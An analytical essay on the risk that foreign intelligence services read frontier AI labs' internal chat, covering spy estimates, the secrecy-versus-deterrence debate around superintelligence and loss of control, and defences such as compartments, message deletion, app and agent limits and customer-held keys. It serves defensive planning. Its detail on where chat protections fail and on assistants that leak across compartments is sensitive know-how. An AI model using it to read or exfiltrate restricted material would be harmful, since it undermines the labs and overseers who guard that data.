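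Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on AI training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in an October 2026 podcast interview that he was "90% sure" China had spies in both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. Unlike Andreessen, Coxon had worked at the labs, but he offered no evidence. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the claim very irresponsible, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*.

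Coxon named no suspects and opposed judging people for being Chinese nationals. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said that employees talked about spies, sometimes as a joke. Such talk shows that colleagues shared his suspicion, but not that any of them had caught a spy. He also claimed that the labs don't run background checks on their employees, but Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets its personnel strictly.

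Coxon's figure isn't absurd for a large workforce. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, each with the same independent chance of working for a foreign service. That chance need only be about 1 in 1,700 for there to be a 90 percent chance that at least one of them does. This calculation doesn't show whether the true rate is higher or lower. If Coxon is right, though, China can already read at least the public channels at both labs.

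### Why the lack of evidence proves little

According to Edouard Harris, who heard the story from an insider, a security official at one lab told a colleague that he wasn't worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. That reasoning holds only if a thief would publish a model that reveals the theft. An intelligence service would have good reason not to, and what it learned from the lab's failed experiments wouldn't be visible in a model anyway.

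The lack of any public report is also weak evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how weak. Let *p* be a reader's estimate, before considering the silence, that a state has read a given lab's chat. Let *d* be the chance that such a break-in would be public by now if it had happened. Assuming that false reports never appear, the estimate after taking the silence into account should be

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

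The table gives the results for several starting estimates.

| Chance a real break-in would be public | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 41% | 74% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |

A break-in becomes public only if someone detects it and someone discloses it. If the chance of detection is 30 percent and the chance of disclosure after that is 60 percent, then *d*, the chance that a break-in becomes public, is 18 percent. In that case, the absence of a public report lowers a starting estimate of 50 percent that a break-in has happened only to 45 percent. The detection and disclosure figures are both guesses. The detection figure is low because most victims of the Exchange Online theft couldn't have noticed it by themselves.

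The 2023 break-in suggests that disclosure is slow but fairly likely once employees know. The Times story came from insiders, not a company announcement, and appeared fifteen months after the staff meeting. The labs also seem more willing to report incidents now. OpenAI referred the recording device to the FBI and announced the discovery, and Anthropic notified federal officials about Cathedral. A lack of reported break-ins in 2026 is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that the labs detected none than it was in 2023, but it is no stronger evidence against break-ins that nobody detected.

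The lack of proof doesn't make it any more likely that China reads the labs' chat. Someone already convinced that it does can explain the lack of proof by saying that good spies leave no trace, but there would also be no trace if nobody had spied.

### What would change the estimate

The strongest new evidence would be traces of a known state group's tools or servers in the access records of a lab's workspace. If a chat supplier admitted that a state had stolen one of its signing keys, the estimated likelihood of state access would rise for every lab on the platform, even before anyone knew which messages the state had read.

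Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of theft than shared improvements. Two good research teams may well find the same improvement independently or read about it in the same paper. They are much less likely to choose the same arbitrary setting or repeat an error that one lab had mentioned only in its own channels. If a Chinese developer's code contained several such matches, theft would be a natural explanation, though a departing employee could have taken the details as easily as a hacker.

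Deceptive emails could also reveal that an outsider is reading a lab's chat. An email to a researcher that mentioned an unannounced project's codename, or a problem discussed in a channel the day before, would suggest that the sender had access to the chat or to someone who could read it. The China-aligned group that posed as an Anthropic employee sent the kind of message that anyone could write from public information.

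The estimate would fall if outside investigators with complete records from both the lab and its supplier found no intrusion. The records would need to go back a year or more, because the zero-day attacks in the study of antivirus records lasted 312 days on average. A search of only the last month would miss an intruder who had copied the archive before then and left.

Signs that an intelligence service had badly misjudged a lab would also be evidence that it lacked access. For example, released documents or a defector might reveal that Chinese analysts expected a model in spring while the lab's channels were discussing a delay until autumn. In that case, the analysts probably weren't reading the channels. The service might still have had access, though, because intelligence agencies often keep their best sources from their own analysts.

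## How much secrecy a lab should aim for

A lab must choose how well to protect its chat without knowing whether a foreign state already reads it. Before buying defences, it needs to decide which information to protect from which attackers, because stopping the most capable states costs far more than stopping criminals. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner urges labs to secure their algorithmic secrets at once, even if this slows research. Dean thinks that keeping those secrets from a top state would require drastically cutting the number of people who know them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises against trying to keep such states out, partly because rivals that can see each other's projects may be less likely to rush for dominance.

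### The case for protecting secrets first

Aschenbrenner argues that labs need strong protection for secrets years before they need it for weights. He says a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have done little for China, whereas a training method discovered today can improve every later model. Labs must still start preparing to protect weights now, because that work also takes years. He complains that labs keep things on "easily hackable SaaS services", a category that includes Slack.

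He argues that strict security is worth slower research, because a lead growing at 90 percent of normal speed is better than one that thieves take immediately. Each lab still has a reason to do too little about security. A lab that slows down by 10 percent is about five weeks behind its own schedule after a year, and its American competitors gain from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a longer national lead. If several labs have made the same discovery, a careful lab's slowdown may achieve nothing, because a careless competitor can leak the discovery anyway.

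Aschenbrenner also expects the US government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thinks labs would lose less time by tightening security gradually. He cites trading firms as evidence that private companies can keep secrets that are quick to explain. People in that business told him they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms keep their edge. However, those firms mostly face competitors rather than intelligence services.

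His comparison assumes that everything leaks without new measures and nothing leaks with them. A simple model covers the cases in between. Let *s* be the lab's pace, equal to 1 if it works openly and 0.9 if it accepts the slowdown. Let *r* be the rival's pace without theft, and *f* the share of the lab's yearly advantage that leaks. The lead then grows each year by (*s* − *r*)(1 − *f*). The table shows how much would have to leak from the open lab before the slowdown was worthwhile.

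| Rival's own pace, compared with the open lab | If secrecy stops all leaks | If secrecy stops half the leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 20% | more than 33% |
| 70% | more than 33% | more than 50% |
| 80% | more than 50% | more than 67% |
| 90% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

Aschenbrenner's advice is sound if China would progress much more slowly without stolen secrets. If Chinese labs stay close behind mainly through their own work, slowing American labs to protect secrets could shrink the American lead. The evidence on Chinese labs doesn't settle which is true, so a lab should start with measures that slow it by much less than 10 percent.

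### What secrecy costs

The 10 percent is Aschenbrenner's untested assumption, and how much security slows research depends on the precautions a lab takes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several that would hardly slow anyone down, such as two-factor login, automatic screen locks and closed blinds during internal presentations. Restricting what researchers can read slows them more, because they can't correct errors in work they don't see.

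One of Aschenbrenner's own examples shows this drawback. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for use in a reactor, and Leo Szilard eventually persuaded him to keep the result secret. The following year Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly in Heidelberg. German scientists had no other figure to check his against, so they chose heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. A lab that hides results from its own teams risks one of them making a similar mistake because it can't check its work against another team's.

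Secrecy can also weaken internal oversight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to showing unredacted reports on its models' risks to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. A lab that told only a few dozen people about a model's dangers would lose that check. Its AI agents would also be less useful, since they can't use discussions they aren't allowed to read.

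The biggest drawback of strict secrecy might be its effect on staff. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and say many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding them would send talent abroad, and protecting secrets from a superpower would also mean moving the remaining staff to an isolated site. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, recommends surveying staff about which restrictions they could work with, and warns that proposals that ignore such drawbacks lead to more inaction.

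### How few people can keep a secret

A lab fails the one-kilobyte measure if a single well-placed employee passes on a few messages, so the number of people with access matters. Dean forecasts that about 2,000 people at the leading American lab will have broad access to recent secrets through 2026, falling to 200 during 2027 and to around 100 by the end of that year. He assumes that 0.5 to 1 percent of them are spies or are coerced into working for a foreign state. The 0.5 percent figure roughly matches his estimate for the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project.

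The table applies his rates to groups of different sizes, assuming each person is equally likely to be compromised. The last row is based on Aschenbrenner's guess that only dozens of people need to know how a given breakthrough works.

| People who know the secret | Chance of at least one spy at 0.5% | Chance of at least one spy at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
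| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 30 | 14% | 26% |

A lab could divide its secrets without dismissing anyone. Suppose 2,000 researchers work in separate groups of 30, and each group knows only its own secrets. At the 0.5 percent rate, the lab would still have about ten spies, but together they would learn an average of 14 percent of the secrets instead of nearly all of them. Dean allows only a tenth, and meeting that limit on average would require groups of about 20. Even then, a competent intelligence service would try to place its spies in the most valuable groups.

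Dean doesn't expect secrets to be safe from an OC5 operation until 2028, after the lab has moved its researchers, disconnected their networks from the internet and given much of the surveillance to AI systems. His forecast also depends on AI doing most of the research, so that fewer people need to know about it. A lab that still relies on thousands of researchers can't limit access to so few people without losing much of its work.

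### The case for letting rivals see

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the danger of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state built it and kept control, its rivals would fear domination, and if that state lost control, everyone would be in danger. Both risks give rivals reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and large data centres are hard to defend. The authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A government that expects sabotage may decide not to race for dominance, but its rivals must know enough about its projects to make the threat credible.

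In the paper's section on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues write that to spy on AI projects at most companies, "all that is necessary is a Slack ...". They cite no evidence for this. It may be true of some companies, but the spies who broke into Microsoft's hosted email needed a stolen key as well as an unknown flaw. Wang, one of the paper's co-authors, is the Meta executive behind that company's planned move to Slack.

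The sentence comes from a passage urging states to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects so that they don't have to resort to missiles. In the paper's example of an escalation ladder, the lowest rung is spying on "workspace communications", staff devices and offices. The next rung is stealing model weights and covertly attacking training runs. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities.

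In a later section, they propose security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who would leak a model out of conviction, roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, so they aren't telling labs to leave their chat open. Terrorists are harder to deter than governments and, in the authors' view, far more likely to use a stolen model to make a biological weapon. If someone publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Trying to stop a superpower as well could take years and would make a rival more suspicious.

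In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that someone who prefers deterrence to an American race for superintelligence should oppose SL5 security, because without it rivals could see more and could use cyberattacks instead of missiles. He presents this as a consequence of that view, not as his own advice. He estimates about a 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.

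### Whether a partial view calms a rival

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies can see enough for deterrence to be stable. He argues that states would mostly count chips and data centres, and could miss an advance in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies would also have to watch at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and progress might come too fast for them to report in time. A state could therefore attack a harmless project by mistake or overlook a dangerous one.

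Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come with any race for superintelligence, whether or not states adopt deterrence. They say intelligence agencies will spy on AI projects anyway. A state that can't see what its rivals are doing could attack early, so they want governments to agree on warnings, limits and inspections. They also cite projections that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. In their view, a hidden and heavily protected race would cause panic.

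They are right that hiding a project doesn't make a rival less afraid of it. But Arnold's objection still matters, because a deterrence policy could fail if states act on bad information. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that an American lab is close to a decisive breakthrough. A Chinese source inside the lab's chat raises the alarm in 90 percent of the years when this is true, and in 10 percent of the years when it isn't. These figures are invented, but they show the trade-off:

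- In 86 percent of years the source raises no alarm, and China can lower its estimate of the danger from 5 percent to 0.6 percent.
- In 14 percent of years the source raises an alarm, and about two-thirds of those alarms are false.

A partial view therefore reassures a government in most years and alarms it in a few. Whether this makes war less likely depends on how the government responds to an alarm. False alarms may do little harm if it asks questions or demands an inspection, but if it attacks, one false alarm could outweigh the benefit of many quiet years. A more accurate source helps a lot. If it gave false alarms in only 2 percent of safe years, about 70 percent of its alarms would be real.

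Chat could give a better view of a lab than satellite pictures of its data centres, though an anxious analyst might take the staff's boasts and guesses literally. Arnold expects states to spread false information about their progress, and a lab that knew someone was reading its chat could do the same there.

### Whether watching is separate from stealing

Arnold sees "a fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing its secrets to win the race. Hendrycks and Khoja don't answer this point. Monitoring and theft are especially hard to separate in chat, because a foreign service that reads a thread to learn how close a lab is to a result may also learn how the lab got there. Reading chat can also help with sabotage, since it shows which systems matter and who runs them.

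Theft might even reduce the risk of war. Delaney points out that a country which expects to catch up by copying has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly suggest that Russia might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that a lead of one or two years leaves time to make powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months forces everyone to rush. The disagreement is partly about whether the extra time for safety work outweighs the risk of provoking an attack.

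A lab can't settle this by leaving its chat weakly protected, because it can't choose who gets in. A criminal group can use a stolen password as easily as a government can. Leaks from an American lab also don't help the United States see into Chinese projects, which Arnold thinks are harder to infiltrate. The deterrence argument is therefore no reason to neglect defenses against attackers up to OC3. It matters when a lab decides whether to also try to keep states out, starting at SL4 and especially at SL5.

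### Whether inspection could replace spying

Agreed inspections might reassure a rival without revealing a lab's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that examines the code and commands at a data centre and reports only whether the site is building a dangerous new model, though they call the idea speculative. Human inspectors couldn't do this as easily, because they might learn or leak sensitive information.

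Arnold objects that states can't rely on verification tools that don't exist yet and may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that early work is promising and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept verification. Even so, they expect inspections to "supplement" spying. A state that wanted to use the training method itself would still have a reason to spy.

If inspections worked, though, states would no longer need access to a lab's chat for reassurance. Delaney recommends research on verification whichever side of the deterrence debate is right. Until a working system exists, a lab that wants to reassure a foreign government can do so more safely through its own government than by keeping its security weak.

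### What the labs' own frameworks require

Many labs publish a framework for managing severe risks from their models. In its framework, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in making new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. The recommendation concerns misuse of models and theft of their weights. Anthropic mentions trade secrets only as a reason for removing details from its public reports.

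Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because competitors with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development. Aschenbrenner gives a similar explanation for why labs underinvest in secrecy. Anthropic does plan to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. This could help catch someone stealing secrets, but it doesn't set a target for how strong an attacker the lab should withstand. Anthropic publishes more detailed security goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which could include such a target.

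The policy also says that developers need not treat each other as threats to their weights if they are all under a credible safety regime. An inspection agreement could therefore lower the security a lab needs. Anthropic doesn't extend this rule to algorithmic secrets.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data as examples of critical assets. Its most specific protections are for unreleased weights. Its staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity would also help protect secrets, but it sets no target for algorithmic secrets or chat. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires extra security during the development of its most dangerous models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details of those measures vague or missing, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI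 was preparing a new version of that framework.

These two labs may not be typical. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar frameworks.

### Choosing a target by type of information

A single level for the whole workspace would either leave the best secrets exposed or slow down everyone's work. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that labs could extend their inventories of internal models to include training data and proprietary algorithms. A lab could use such an inventory to set its targets as follows:

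1. List the types of information that appear in chat, including what connected apps post there.
2. For each type, estimate how much lead a rival would gain from it and how soon it would go out of date.
3. Count the people and AI agents that need it. If hundreds do, don't claim that it is safe from a top-priority state operation.
4. Ask the teams what tighter access would cost them, and try it with one team before imposing it on all.
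5. Write down the strongest attacker the lab intends to stop. If the chat platform can't meet that level, keep the information off it.
6. Ask whether competitors hold the same secret with weaker protection. If they do, a common standard may achieve more than another restriction at one lab.

The following targets are a possible first draft. They apply RAND's levels to secrets, as Dean does, and assume that the lab still needs a large research staff.

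| Information | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Method behind an unreleased breakthrough | SL4, or SL5 with government help | A few sentences could be worth years of ordinary progress |
| Collected summaries of research results | SL4 | They save a thief the work of searching |
| Routine experimental results | SL3 | Many researchers need them, and most soon lose their value |
| Training schedules and chip capacity | SL3 | They show progress without the method, but could help a saboteur |
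| Details of unfixed flaws in a model or system | SL4 until fixed | An attacker could use them immediately |
| General findings about a model's dangers | SL2 | Employees need to see them in order to object |
| Release dates and business plans | SL3 | They are useful mainly to competitors, and only for a short time |
| Passwords and access tokens | Never in chat | They open other systems |

If a lab kept breakthrough methods out of its general workspace, a state that broke in could still see roughly how fast the lab was moving, but would have a harder time learning how to copy its work. The lab should review its list of restricted methods whenever it makes a major discovery, since hundreds of people may read a seemingly routine result before anyone realizes it is the start of a breakthrough.

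## Limiting what a compromised platform can show

A lab can't be sure of keeping every intruder out of its chat, but it can limit what an intruder would find there. It can start by changing habits and settings on its current platform. If it also wants protection against a state with access to the supplier's servers, it has to move some conversations elsewhere.

RAND's 2024 scale covered only model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends it to algorithmic secrets, describing what a lab would need at each of five levels to keep an unpublished method from the matching class of attacker. The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts and a literature review, and RAND warns against using them as a compliance checklist, but they are the most detailed public guide to protecting what researchers tell each other.

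### Deciding what doesn't belong in chat

The lab first has to sort its topics by sensitivity so that it knows which discussions to restrict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider how short a secret is, how many people need it, whether it works on many kinds of model, and how long rivals would take to find it themselves. A training trick that fits in two sentences and would give a rival a year's advantage belongs in the top class, while discussion of a repair to one data centre's cabling can stay in an ordinary channel.

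Sorting threads by sensitivity takes team leads some time and stops no attack by itself. It fails when the labels fall behind the research. A thread may begin as a routine bug hunt and contain a breakthrough by the third day, and the same method may also appear in code and in a design document and be known to several people. Cautious staff can also mark everything as highly restricted, after which nobody takes the label seriously. Three classes are probably enough, with a named person who can move a thread to a higher class the same day.

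The lab can then move the top class of discussions out of the general workspace. A second workspace with the same supplier would protect them from someone with a stolen login to the first, but probably not from an intruder on the supplier's servers. To protect them from such an intruder, the lab needs a separate system or a meeting room.

Researchers who moved off Slack would miss it. Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, calls Slack the glue that holds OpenAI together. A team that leaves it gives up the shared search, the assistants, and the chance that someone in another group will see a question and know the answer. If the replacement is awkward, people will go back to Slack for quick questions or use a personal messaging app that the lab can't manage. RAND's level 2 already bans sensitive discussion by text message, personal email and unmanaged apps, but staff are more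 likely to follow that rule if the approved system is nearly as easy to use.

### Restricting channels to those who need them

Most research discussion will stay on the general platform, where the lab can limit who reads each channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of Dr Chen, an invented data researcher who needs to know how another team's new training recipe depends on the choice of data. The recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power.

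- With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.
- At level 1 the lab has better logins and encryption, but any employee can still open the recipe.
- At level 2 the training team's leader sends her a summary of how the results vary with the data, which is all she needs.
- At level 3 each team has a meaningless codename and the lab logs the transfer of the summary. An alert goes off because these two teams have never exchanged material before.
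- At level 4 two people must approve the transfer, and each team's files have separate encryption keys.
- At level 5 Chen doesn't know who is on the other team. A security officer checks the summary, and staff carry it between buildings on a storage device.

An intruder with Chen's account would find the full recipe in the first two cases and only a summary in the others. Level 2 requires only a manager, a team leader and perhaps a day's delay. The later levels are much more burdensome. RAND's experts mostly agreed that strict measures work but slow people down, and disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justifies the lost productivity.

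OpenAI has tried something similar. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the report relied on unnamed people close to the company. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the effort began in 2024 and accelerated after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

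OpenAI called its approach "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff developing the reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that this applied to conversations in shared office space. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later refined the policy. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

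Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown, so we can't use OpenAI's experience to test Aschenbrenner's guess of 10 percent. Summaries like the one Chen received at level 2 could address the complaint about everything or nothing, because a colleague outside the tent can often use a result without knowing the method behind it.

Compartments usually weaken through small exceptions. People change projects and keep their old channels, executives join everything, and someone adds a bot to every channel. A lab can limit this by having each membership expire after a few months unless the channel's owner renews it. It will also face pressure to loosen its compartments, because the employers described by UC Today want more conversation in public channels so that AI agents can read it.

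### Deleting old messages

Chat messages accumulate unless someone decides to delete them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Dealing with Teams Chat Messages When People Leave* (2024) gives the example of one Teams user whose mailbox held 24,103 stored items dating back to at least September 2018, or about 340 a month over nearly six years. A thief who copied that mailbox would have obtained all of them, and a retention policy would have left fewer to steal.

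Automatic deletion limits how much message history a thief can take, but researchers also lose the record of what failed and why. A new employee may then repeat an experiment that a colleague abandoned a year earlier. The lab can ask teams to write up important decisions before the thread expires. This takes time, and a thief would want the collected results even more than the original messages, so they need tighter access restrictions than the channel had.

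Deletion also fails when copies survive elsewhere:

- A lawsuit may oblige the lab to keep messages it had planned to delete. In Teams, a legal hold on a person or team preserves their messages, Microsoft explains.
- In a channel shared with a contractor or supplier, each organisation gets its own indexed copy, according to Slack. A partner that leaves the channel may keep an archive.
- AI summaries can outlast their sources. Slack deletes a stored recap if someone deletes the messages behind it, but a summary that an automated workflow posts to another channel or document stays for as long as that place's settings allow.
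- Employees take screenshots, and connected apps may store what they have read.

At level 4, RAND wants working copies of secrets to expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to delete them.

### Removing credentials

RAND's experts thought that even amateur attackers (OC1) could exploit exposed credentials, so the lab should search new and archived messages for passwords and tokens.

The lab has to cancel any credential posted in chat, preferably before deleting the message, since somebody may already have copied it. Staff also need another way to share access, such as a password vault that lets a colleague log in without seeing the password. The drawbacks are small, mostly false alarms and a little delay.

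Automatic scanners work best on access keys with a standard format. They can easily miss a password that someone describes indirectly, such as "the usual one with a 7 on the end", or one in a photograph of a whiteboard. Deleting messages after a short period helps with forgotten credentials but doesn't protect recently posted ones.

### Limiting apps and agents

A connected app that can read every channel can undermine the restrictions on them. The lab should list every app with access to its workspace, who asked for it and what it can read, and remove any that nobody uses. The rest should get access to named channels for a limited time, and their tokens should work only from the app maker's servers, a restriction that might have hindered the thief in the Drift case. According to Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private*, the search feature connects to outside services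 under similar rules, requesting only the permissions it needs, not storing the outside data in Slack's databases, and losing access when a user or administrator withdraws it.

AI agents are harder to restrict because they combine material from many places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant may show restricted information to employees not cleared to see it. If one assistant has read both Dr Chen's channels and the training team's, it could reveal the recipe when answering a question from Chen, without anyone intending a leak. Giving each compartment its own assistant, with its own memory, avoids this but makes the answers less useful.

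OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in August 2026 that many people there connect their ChatGPT to Slack (quoted in Willison, 2026). An intruder in one of those ChatGPT accounts might be able to request Slack messages through it, so the lab has to protect ChatGPT logins as carefully as Slack logins. Hacktron's researchers got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts a month before Brockman's post, though it isn't known whether those accounts were connected to Slack.

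OpenAI's security team reportedly has an assistant with much wider access. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a single-source report in The Information that the team uses the assistant to trace leaks and that it can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email. Anyone who took over that tool could search across every compartment. A lab that wants such a tool should require two people to start each search and keep the tool disconnected between searches.

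At level 4, RAND excludes AI coding assistants that send secrets to an outside company. Most businesses would find that expensive, but a frontier lab can run its own model on its own servers. The restrictions will still annoy researchers, and some will paste text into an unapproved assistant.

### Securing logins and devices

A lab can introduce passkeys, which defeat fake login pages, and managed devices while it is still sorting its topics, because neither depends on the earlier steps. The lab controls the settings on a managed device, so it can install updates, require encryption and erase a lost phone. RAND expects managed devices by level 2, along with an approved list of browser extensions. At level 3, it bars personal devices from AI research and adds limits on copying text and taking screenshots.

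The chat platform itself has to restrict which devices can connect, or an intruder can log in from another machine. Microsoft lets customers limit Teams to devices that meet their security policies. Staff then have to carry a second phone or stop answering messages from their own, and contractors need laptops from the lab. At an assumed $2,000 each, 500 laptops would cost $1 million, which is small compared with the $78 million reported for training GPT-4.

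These controls fail if the help desk will register a new device for anyone who sounds convincing, or if executives get exemptions. They also can't stop an employee who photographs the screen, or a phone exploit that works on a fully updated device.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has kept 24 months of chat at a steady 660 MB a month, the rough estimate given earlier. The archive holds about 15.8 GB. If the lab cuts its history to three months, it removes 21 months of chat, or 87.5 percent of the archive, from what a one-time thief could copy.

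If the lab also divided its chat into 40 equal compartments and gave each employee access to only one, a stolen account would expose 1/40 of the content, or 2.5 percent. The table gives the amount an intruder could copy, either in one visit or by taking the history on the first day and then staying for a year.

| Measures in place | One account, one visit | One account, a year | Supplier's servers, one visit | Supplier's servers, a year |
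|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with every channel open to all | 15.8 GB | 23.8 GB | 15.8 GB | 23.8 GB |
| Three months' history | 2.0 GB | 9.9 GB | 2.0 GB | 9.9 GB |
| 40 compartments | 0.40 GB | 0.59 GB | 15.8 GB | 23.8 GB |
| Both | 0.05 GB | 0.25 GB | 2.0 GB | 9.9 GB |

Deleting messages after three months doesn't protect those written while an intruder is present, because the intruder copies them well before they are deleted. Compartments don't protect against an intruder on the supplier's servers, which store every compartment and control access to them. Even with both measures in place, an intruder who stays on those servers for a year gets 9.9 GB, including every new message.

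The figure of 87.5 percent also somewhat overstates the benefit of the cut. If the lab's message volume doubles each year, more of the archive is recent and the cut removes only 79 percent of it. If each message also loses half its value to a thief every six months, the cut removes about 59 percent of the archive's value.

Compartments protect less when many messages are outside them or an attacker steals several accounts. If 40 percent of messages are in channels open to everyone and the rest are split evenly among the 40 compartments, one stolen account shows 41.5 percent of the total. At the 80 percent public messaging that Zapier's chief executive recommends, it shows 80.5 percent, and the compartments make little difference. Ten stolen accounts, each from a randomly chosen compartment, would show about 22 percent of the restricted content on average, and 28 would show just over half.

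### Five ways to run the chat

To protect messages from an intruder on the supplier's servers, the lab has to change who can decrypt them or where they are stored. The table compares five designs, on the assumption that the lab has set up each one properly and the attacker has made only the break-in named at the top of the column.

| Design | One account | One connected app | Supplier's live servers | A user's device |
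|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hosted service | Whatever the user can open or search | Whatever the app may read | Potentially every message in every workspace | Whatever the user can open |
| Hosted service with customer-held keys | Whatever the user can open or search | Whatever the app may read | Potentially every message, until the lab withdraws its keys | Whatever the user can open |
| Self-run server | Whatever the user can open, if the intruder can reach the server | Whatever the app may read | No stored messages, but possibly a way to tamper with updates | Whatever the user can open |
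| End-to-end encrypted chat | Little or no history without the user's device or keys | Only conversations that include the app | Who talks to whom and when, but not the text | Messages stored on the device and new ones as they arrive |
| Isolated network | Nothing from outside the network | Only what apps inside the network may read, with no direct way out | No stored messages, but possibly a tampered update | Nothing from an ordinary laptop; from a terminal inside, whatever its user can open |

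If a lab runs its own chat server, an intruder on that server could read everything there, just as an intruder at the supplier could on a hosted platform. No design can protect messages from someone who controls the device an employee reads them on.

### Why holding the keys isn't enough

With customer-held keys, the lab controls the master key that protects its stored messages. Slack has sold this since 2019 as Enterprise Key Management, an add-on for its Enterprise plan. The lab keeps the master key in its own account at Amazon's cloud company, AWS, and gives Slack permission to use it. Slack described the process when it launched the product:

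1. An employee posts a message, and Slack's servers ask AWS for a data key that covers one channel for one hour.
2. The servers encrypt the message with the data key and store it.
3. When a colleague opens the channel, the servers get AWS to unlock the data key, decrypt the message and send it to the colleague's screen.
4. They keep the unlocked key in memory for up to five minutes, so that they don't have to ask again for every message.

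An intruder who controls the servers that handle the text can read the lab's messages without stealing the master key. The lab has already authorised those servers to decrypt them, so the intruder can use that permission or capture the text as it passes through memory.

Search is another weak point. Slack keeps each of these customers' search indexes on a separate encrypted disk. When someone searches, the servers unlock the disk and leave it unlocked for five minutes before checking that they still have permission. If 3,000 employees each search five times in a ten-hour day, someone searches every 2.4 seconds on average, so the index is effectively unlocked all day.

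Customer-held keys protect against someone who steals a disk or a backup. They also let the lab revoke Slack's access to stored text without waiting for Slack to act. Revocation should take effect within about five minutes, and the lab can limit it to a single channel or period. The lab also gets its own record of key requests. A workspace with 1,000 channels, each active eight hours a day for 22 days a month, would use about 4.2 million data keys in two years, so an intruder who decrypted the whole archive message by message would leave millions of entries in that record. But the intruder would need only one key to read the index, which shows which words occur in which messages.

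Channel names, topics, file names and membership lists may be encrypted with keys that Slack holds, not the lab. The lab should therefore give sensitive channels meaningless codenames, as RAND recommends at level 3, and do the same for files. A file name like "new-optimiser-halves-cost.pdf" reveals the result even to someone who can't open the file.

Microsoft's version for Teams has the same basic limit. Customers authorise Microsoft's services to use their keys for search indexing and legal searches, and Microsoft's *Service encryption and Customer Key* states that the encryption "doesn't prevent Microsoft personnel from accessing customer data". Microsoft also holds its own "availability key". In Teams, the customer's key covers only messages sent after the customer turns it on, whereas Slack also re-encrypts existing messages.

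### What end-to-end encryption gives up

With end-to-end encryption, the supplier's server holds only scrambled text, which it can't search by word. Search has to run on each device and covers only the messages stored there. A new employee may see nothing from before they joined, unless the app passes on the older keys.

Assistants have the same problem. A lab could run one on each user's device or add it to the conversation as a participant, but whoever controls the computer running the assistant could then read the conversation too. An assistant that answered questions from the whole company's history would need access to nearly every channel, which would recreate the central target the encryption was meant to remove.

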